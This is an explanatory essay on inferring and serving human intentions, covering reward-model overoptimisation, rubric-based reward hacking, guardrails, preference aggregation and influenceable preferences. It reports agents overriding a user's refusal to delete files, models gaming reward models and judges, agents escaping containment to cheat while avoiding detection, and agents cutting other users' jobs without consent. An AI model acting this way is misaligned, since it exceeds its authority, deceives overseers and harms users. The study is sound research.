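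If the agent's original estimate of 99 percent was right, obeying the user's refusal gives up an expected value of about 4. But suppose the agent was overconfident and only 90 percent of users in this situation want the folder deleted. Then, after a refusal, the probability that the user wants it deleted is 50 percent, and deletion has an expected value of −25. So after a refusal, binding correction is the better policy if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the agent was overconfident in this way.

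When an agent overrides a user's refusal to delete a folder, its behaviour looks the same whether it is right or wrong about what the user wants. It reports the same confidence, plans the same deletion and gives the same reason for ignoring the refusal, which is that users sometimes make mistakes. Over many folders, the agent's errors become visible if somebody notices which ones they needed. But an agent that no longer asks receives less of the evidence that could correct it, and a user may not miss a deleted folder for months. With a single irreversible decision, the user may discover the error only after the damage is done.

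## What happens when an agent optimises an inferred goal

So far, the folder agent has gone wrong by misjudging a single action. Another problem arises when an agent chooses among thousands of plans by picking the one with the highest estimated value. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it. Even if the estimates are right on average across all the plans, the estimate for the chosen plan will usually be too high.

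### Why search finds the errors

Suppose the agent compares 100 plans for freeing disk space. The plans' true values follow a bell curve, and each estimate contains an independent error that averages zero and varies as much as the true values do. The plan with the best estimate will typically look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that advantage is real:

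real advantage = estimated advantage × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so the plan is really only about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. That is still a good plan, and searching through more plans would find a better one.

An agent that knew the size of its errors could halve every estimated advantage. An agent with a correct posterior makes this adjustment automatically, so search does not mislead it. The danger comes from errors that the agent's model does not allow for. Suppose one plan in 1,000 also deletes the user's backups. Such a plan is worth −60, but the agent values it at +20, more than any other kind of plan. This adds only 0.08 to the average error. An agent that considers 10 random plans has a 1 percent chance of finding one that deletes the backups, while an agent that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and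 choose it.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a goal omits something people value. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.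 The sum of revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete goal for long enough will push the person's utility below any level one cares to name, if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can have this effect.
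- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If well-being cannot drop below zero, for example, the damage is limited.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that averages over a posterior if the goals it considers plausible together cover every attribute, because the average then includes every attribute. The average may still give some attributes too little weight. But if none of the goals includes community well-being, the average will leave it out too.

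Keeping the omitted attributes constant would also prevent the loss, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people could keep updating the goal to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates and does not waste resources. If it might waste them, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

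An inferred goal can also be wrong because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage can cause severe misalignment. Suppose an agent earns 100 for finishing a job, but the next job is 1,000 steps away and an intermediate stage wrongly earns 5 per step. The agent would average about 0.1 per step by finishing jobs and 5 per step by staying at the intermediate stage. An agent that inferred goals from behaviour could wrongly reward the intermediate stage if it saw people working towards it and concluded that they valued it for its own sake.

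### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Checking the results with people would have taken a very large number of ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

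They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. The gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

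reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the score would peak when choosing from about 150 answers. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

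Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues think α partly reflects ordinary noise, while β mostly reflects how the proxy handles answers unlike its training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true until they become far too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

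The formula suggests that if developers retrained the proxy on fresh feedback at k evenly spaced points, the final gold score would rise by β × d × log k, assuming α and β stayed the same. This gives developers a reason to keep consulting people even when a proxy seems accurate.

The gold model is a stand-in, so the experiment does not measure the gap between the preferences people report and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

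### Whether uncertainty helps

Reward models trained separately may disagree about an answer unlike their training data, and that disagreement could serve as a warning that a single model can't provide. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a set-up like Gao's, but also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for the variance of the scores.

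With best-of-n sampling, neither the lowest score nor the disagreement penalty led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small penalty on KL divergence to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

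Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five networks and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

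Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. On one task, the summaries they selected beat the original model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85 percent for single models. But all members shared some errors. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. On a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length.

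The benefit of an ensemble depends on its members making different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful plan. If their errors are independent, all five will approve it one time in 100,000. If all the errors come from the same misleading data, all five will approve it 10 percent of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that when the members share a bias, the ensemble converges on the policy that is best for the biased average.

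Bayesian reward models are meant to represent uncertainty about the reward directly, but approximate versions may have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that it could affect Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, and epistemic neural networks, which are designed to represent uncertainty. These methods do not measure how far an answer is from the training data, so they can assign low uncertainty to answers unlike any in that data. Even an exact posterior would help only if it included a hypothesis under which the extra lists were not an improvement.

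### Gaming judges and rubrics

Language models that judge answers have the same problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the quality.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model, either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B), scored each answer against a rubric. Three frontier models then checked the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected.

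| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. In Omar's case, a judge might credit a robot with removing all the dirty dishes when it had removed the plates but left the cups.

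A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

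About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. This looks like an example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, with conciseness and accuracy as the neglected attributes. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and their reference judges were also language models.

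They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the rubric, to produce the kind of answers it typically gives when it can see the rubric. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same point as the frontier models' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Developers could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

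*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so the model cannot rely on any one criterion being included. This is a crude way of making the goal uncertain. It raised the scores that a stronger judge gave to answers on unfamiliar questions by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Neither method can guarantee that the rubric covers everything people care about.

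Frontier agents now cheat in more serious ways. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. The reports he cites include OpenAI's account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that training on human approval can reward deceiving or flattering the raters, and that larger models trained for longer will be better at finding such strategies.

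The controlled experiments do not show that larger models game their rewards more. Gao and colleagues found similar over-optimisation in language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found similar rises in wrongly credited criteria at 7, 14 and 32 billion. But none of these models could have escaped containment, so the results provide little evidence about the behaviour that worries Bengio.

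### Training the agent with its guardrail

Search can also exploit a guardrail's estimates, which is why Bengio wants to train the policy and the guardrail as one network. He told 80,000 Hours that the network could give a confidence interval around each probability and reject a question when it detected that its answer was unreliable. Suppose the limit on the risk of harm is 5 percent, and the guardrail estimates a 2 percent risk for each of two plans. The interval runs from 1 to 3 percent for the first plan and from 0 to 40 percent for the second. A guardrail that used only the estimates would allow both plans, but one that used the upper ends of the intervals would reject the second. Training could then steer the policy away from such plans.

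The evidence for this is indirect. Coste and colleagues reduced over-optimisation by penalising disagreement between reward models, which supports the general idea. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated answers chosen by another model with the same pretraining, and a policy and a guardrail in one network would share even more. If the network had learned that "clear out" always means delete, the policy would propose deleting Maria's files and the guardrail would confidently approve, although neither was trying to exploit the other. Joint training gives up some of the independence that Rob Wiblin, in the same interview, described as one attraction of using Scientist AI to monitor existing agents.

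*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not consistently improve safety. The most useful version helped some agents in some environments, but it could reduce the number of tasks they completed and cost much more to run. These results are a reason for caution about prediction-based guardrails, but the paper did not test joint training.

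Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers only the predictor, so direct evidence would have to come from experiments. Researchers could test joint training by adapting Gao and colleagues' experiment, optimising the policy harder and harder and checking whether actual harm rose while the guardrail's estimate stayed low. They would have to include cases where the guardrail was confident but wrong, because a policy that avoided only the cases where the guardrail was unsure would still act on those mistakes.

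## Whose intentions count, and whether intentions are the right target

Suppose an agent could infer everyone's intentions perfectly, leaving no errors for a search to exploit. It would still need to know whose intentions to serve when people disagree, which version of a person to serve when they change, and what to do when someone wants something harmful. It would also need a reason to treat people's wants as its goal.

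### One action for several people

Two people have to choose one of five options together, and each has rated every option out of 10. The ratings come from an example by Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

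Option C has the highest sum, but the first person would hardly enjoy it. Option D gives the less satisfied person the best outcome. Knowing exactly what both people want is therefore not enough to determine which option the agent should pick.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to a robot that serves N people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises

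E[W(R_1, …, R_N)]

where W is a social welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the lowest of them. The average, E, takes care of the robot's uncertainty about what each person wants. But no evidence about the people determines W, so the designers have to choose it. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on that choice.

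Adding up rewards also raises the scale problem again, this time between people. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards across all the options add up to 1. If we rescale the ratings above this way, even the sum now favours D over C, by about 0.55 to 0.52.

People who know the rule can also exploit it. If the agent picks the option with the highest sum, the first person can get D by rating it 10 instead of 4. If it picks the option with the highest minimum, the second person can get C by rating everything else 0. Changing the rule does not remove the problem. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if a rule does not involve chance, can produce three or more outcomes, and never rewards dishonesty, then one person dictates the result.

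In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users' tweets in 2016. Pranksters needed less than a day to make it post racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples. The paper's remedy is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. A person then cares about

β × value of their own work + value of what the robot does afterwards

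Here β measures how much more people care about their own work than about the robot's. If values are whole numbers from 0 to M, a person who acts dishonestly in a single choice loses at least β and gains at most M, so honesty is best whenever β is greater than M. This condition is demanding. If values go up to 10, people must care more than ten times as much about their own work. Smaller values of β still help. In a vote between three options by three people, a third of preferences gave a voter reason to mislead when β was 0, but only a ninth did when β was 1. The remedy does little for an agent that takes instructions in words, because people lose almost nothing by exaggerating in a message.

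An agent can also hand the choice of rule back to the people concerned. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 sets of ratings for which the two rules disagreed. When the prompt did not specify who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option 93 to 98 percent of the time. When the user reserved that choice, the models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to decide. When the user left the choice to the model, all three always made one, but their choices differed. On the invented ratings, Qwen picked the option with the highest sum 81 percent of the time and Claude 53 percent. All three applied either rule perfectly when told to, so a lack of skill does not explain the differences.

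Handing the choice back works if the people can agree on a rule. If they can't, each person could have their own agent, but the agents would then have to share whatever their users share. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this with 4 to 16 simulated researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible total value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't.

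Total value is one possible choice of W. In the same experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with interference usually had higher totals, so a designer who looked only at the total would have approved of the interference.

### People who change, and agents that change them

A similar problem arises when one person's intentions change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may understand both requests perfectly and still not know which to follow.

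The two Alices differ from two separate people because the assistant can influence which one exists. In an ordinary assistance game, what the person wants, θ, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let θ change, partly in response to what the agent does. Each action's reward then depends on which θ judges it:

total = Σ reward of the action at time t, as judged by θ

In the main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each one after that at +100. If the agent scores each round by Bob's judgement at the time, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third round onwards. He ends up satisfied, though he would have objected at the start.

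Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts:

| The judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The agent converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | The agent converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| The person's at the start | If Bob already believes in conspiracies, the agent keeps him that way |
| The one they would have had at each moment without the AI | The agent cannot help them develop beyond that, and may still change them |
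| The person's at each moment, if the agent leaves their preferences to develop naturally | The agent may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | The agent offers clickbait that the person soon regrets |
| That of one version the designers prefer | The designers have to justify their choice, and the agent may still change the person |
| Every version's, with none worse off than if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

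Hibbard's and Kosoy's designs use the values people had before the AI could influence them, which is close to using the person's judgement at the start. This is meant to remove the agent's reason to change anyone, but it doesn't always. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him a poet, however unhappy he was.

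The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It would allow a language tutor if both the beginner and the fluent speaker they might become preferred lessons to no lessons. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because one version of him hates conspiracy theories and the other wants them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict an agent to help that every version of the person would accept, which often means doing nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk being wrong. Better inference would not remove this trade-off, because the analysis already assumes that the agent knows every θ and how its actions change θ.

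They respond to their own result by arguing that people help each other through changes of mind all the time, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self should prevail, and that assistants might learn to do the same. This hope is reasonable for an agent that behaves much as a friend would, but less so for one that, unlike a friend, searches through thousands of plans for the one that will make someone easiest to please.

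In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the second side of the trade-off. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape preferences, so designers should aim to govern that influence. The resulting changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection and that do not come from manipulation. Even the wording of a question can influence the answer. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear the chance of survival than the equivalent chance of death. Maria might likewise answer differently if her agent offered to "free up space" than if it offered to "destroy the bridge records". An agent that asks before acting therefore still influences her, and somebody has to decide which wording is fair.

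### Harmful intentions and society's limits

Some intentions are clear, stable and harmful. Suppose Maria wants the bridge files deleted because she knows a court is about to demand them. Inferring her goal perfectly would only help her agent destroy the evidence more thoroughly.

This is why Bengio's outline for an agent pairs the user's goal with a safety goal. The predictor can estimate the risk of harm, but it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the guardrail's threshold "a normative choice" that society makes, depending on the kind of harm. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked how such a system would know about human values, Bengio answered that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, hopefully a democratic one, with people setting the red lines.

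The choice of risk limit can matter as much as the prediction. Suppose a farm's agent proposes an irrigation plan, and the predictor estimates a 2 percent chance that it will damage a nearby wetland. A 1 percent limit would block the plan, while a 5 percent limit would allow it. Farmers and conservationists could agree on the estimate and still want different limits, so setting one again requires combining several people's preferences. Society would also have to decide how far an agent should protect people from themselves, such as whether anyone else should have a say in Alice eating fast food.

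If "harm" is left in ordinary language, the guardrail will probably reject a request when the meaning of harm is unclear. The agent may then refuse to do something that half of a community considers harmful and the other half doesn't. Refusing is cautious, but it isn't neutral in these disagreements, because it gives the people who consider the action harmful what they wanted.

A safety goal also doesn't help if the people in charge of the system remove it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his guarantees do not stop bad people from using AI for bad ends. He thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI. He proposes a treaty under which several countries would develop AI safely, share its benefits and agree not to use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that such a coalition could oppress everyone outside it, or that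 one member could take it over. Bengio replied that it should begin with democracies under clear commitments and grow to include the whole world.

### From what people want to what an agent should do

Bengio's answer assumes that people can supply the norms and the predictor can supply the facts. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that methods for learning values blur the distinction between the two. The argument starts from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Armstrong and Mindermann compared the problem of inferring wants from behaviour to this gap, but Spizzirri's point would apply even if an agent had solved that problem, because an accurate description of what people want does not by itself establish what ought to be done.

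A designer might answer that an assistance game assumes the person has a utility function and uses data only to estimate it, so it does not derive values from data. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice", because it turns a description of the person's behaviour into instructions for the machine.

Spizzirri also thinks the assumption is false. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he is right, no single scale can rank every outcome, and the utility function the robot is meant to estimate does not exist. The robot's model allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one.

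Defenders can accept the point about Hume and keep the method. "Help this person get what they want, within limits" is a normative premise that designers can state openly and defend. Any agent, including one with a hand-written reward, needs some premise of this kind. The objection does show that the premise needs an argument, and that more data about behaviour will not provide one.

Berlin's point requires a change to the model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, Maria might rank neither a client's privacy nor the public's right to know above the other. An agent could then rule out options that are worse in every respect and leave the rest open. Spizzirri objects that the agent must eventually choose one, and that it can do so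 only by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person each time. Asking seems right for a rare and important decision, but it would be impractical for an agent that makes thousands of such choices a day.

Spizzirri criticizes goals that stop changing, and calls Russell's approach a genuine improvement because the agent remains open to correction, but worries that the concepts themselves will change. An assistant might learn that consent means explicit approval, then become so trusted that users approve things they would once have refused. Updating the probabilities of the assistant's hypotheses would not help unless those hypotheses distinguished approval from freely given consent.

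Bengio and colleagues make a more limited claim for Scientist AI in their 2026 safety paper. The training data records contested moral claims as things people said. Everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whether or not that statement can be true or false. The design therefore does not assume that moral truths exist or that they don't. If moral truths do exist, the paper does not guarantee that the predictor will converge on them, and its argument for accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

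This limit affects which questions an agent can rely on the predictor to answer. "Would deleting these files break the court's order?" has a factual answer if the order is clear, but "Would deleting them be wrong?" may not. The predictor could still return a number for the second question, but the accuracy argument would not support it. "Harm" falls between the two, since people use the word both to describe damage and to condemn it. For any assurance about the guardrail's answers, society will have to define harm in terms of events that a predictor can forecast.

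### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, rather than satisfy the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job would follow the norms of that job.

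The paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale, such as when weighing the price of a flight against the number of stops. Beyond such tasks, it argues, preferences depend too much on context and change too often to serve as a target. It also objects to adding up preferences across people, partly because the total may not track anyone's welfare and people have reasons to misreport their preferences. People with very different aims may still be able to agree on how a particular system should behave.

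Role norms would settle some of the cases above. A good records clerk does not destroy files that a court is about to demand, whatever the manager wants, so Maria's agent would refuse without weighing her preferences against the court's. A good assistant would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to improve its ratings, even though he would be pleased afterwards.

*Worse Together* contains indirect evidence that shared rules can help agents with different users. In its simulated clinic, each patient had an agent, and fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent never to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With Claude Opus 5, the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one in 95.3 percent of cases, up from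 70.5 percent. A single agent serving everyone achieved this in 84.3 percent of cases. But the researchers wrote the rules, and nobody disputed that urgent patients should come first.

Defenders of preferences can reply that negotiation doesn't solve the problem of combining what people want, because the parties still have to decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree. Norms also leave hard cases open. One person may think a good assistant respects Alice's latest request, and another that it holds her to the earlier one. An agent also has to work out what a norm means before following it, as Maria's agent did with the rule about records the firm needs. It would still need to assign probabilities to different interpretations, both of what the parties to the norm had agreed and of what Maria wanted.
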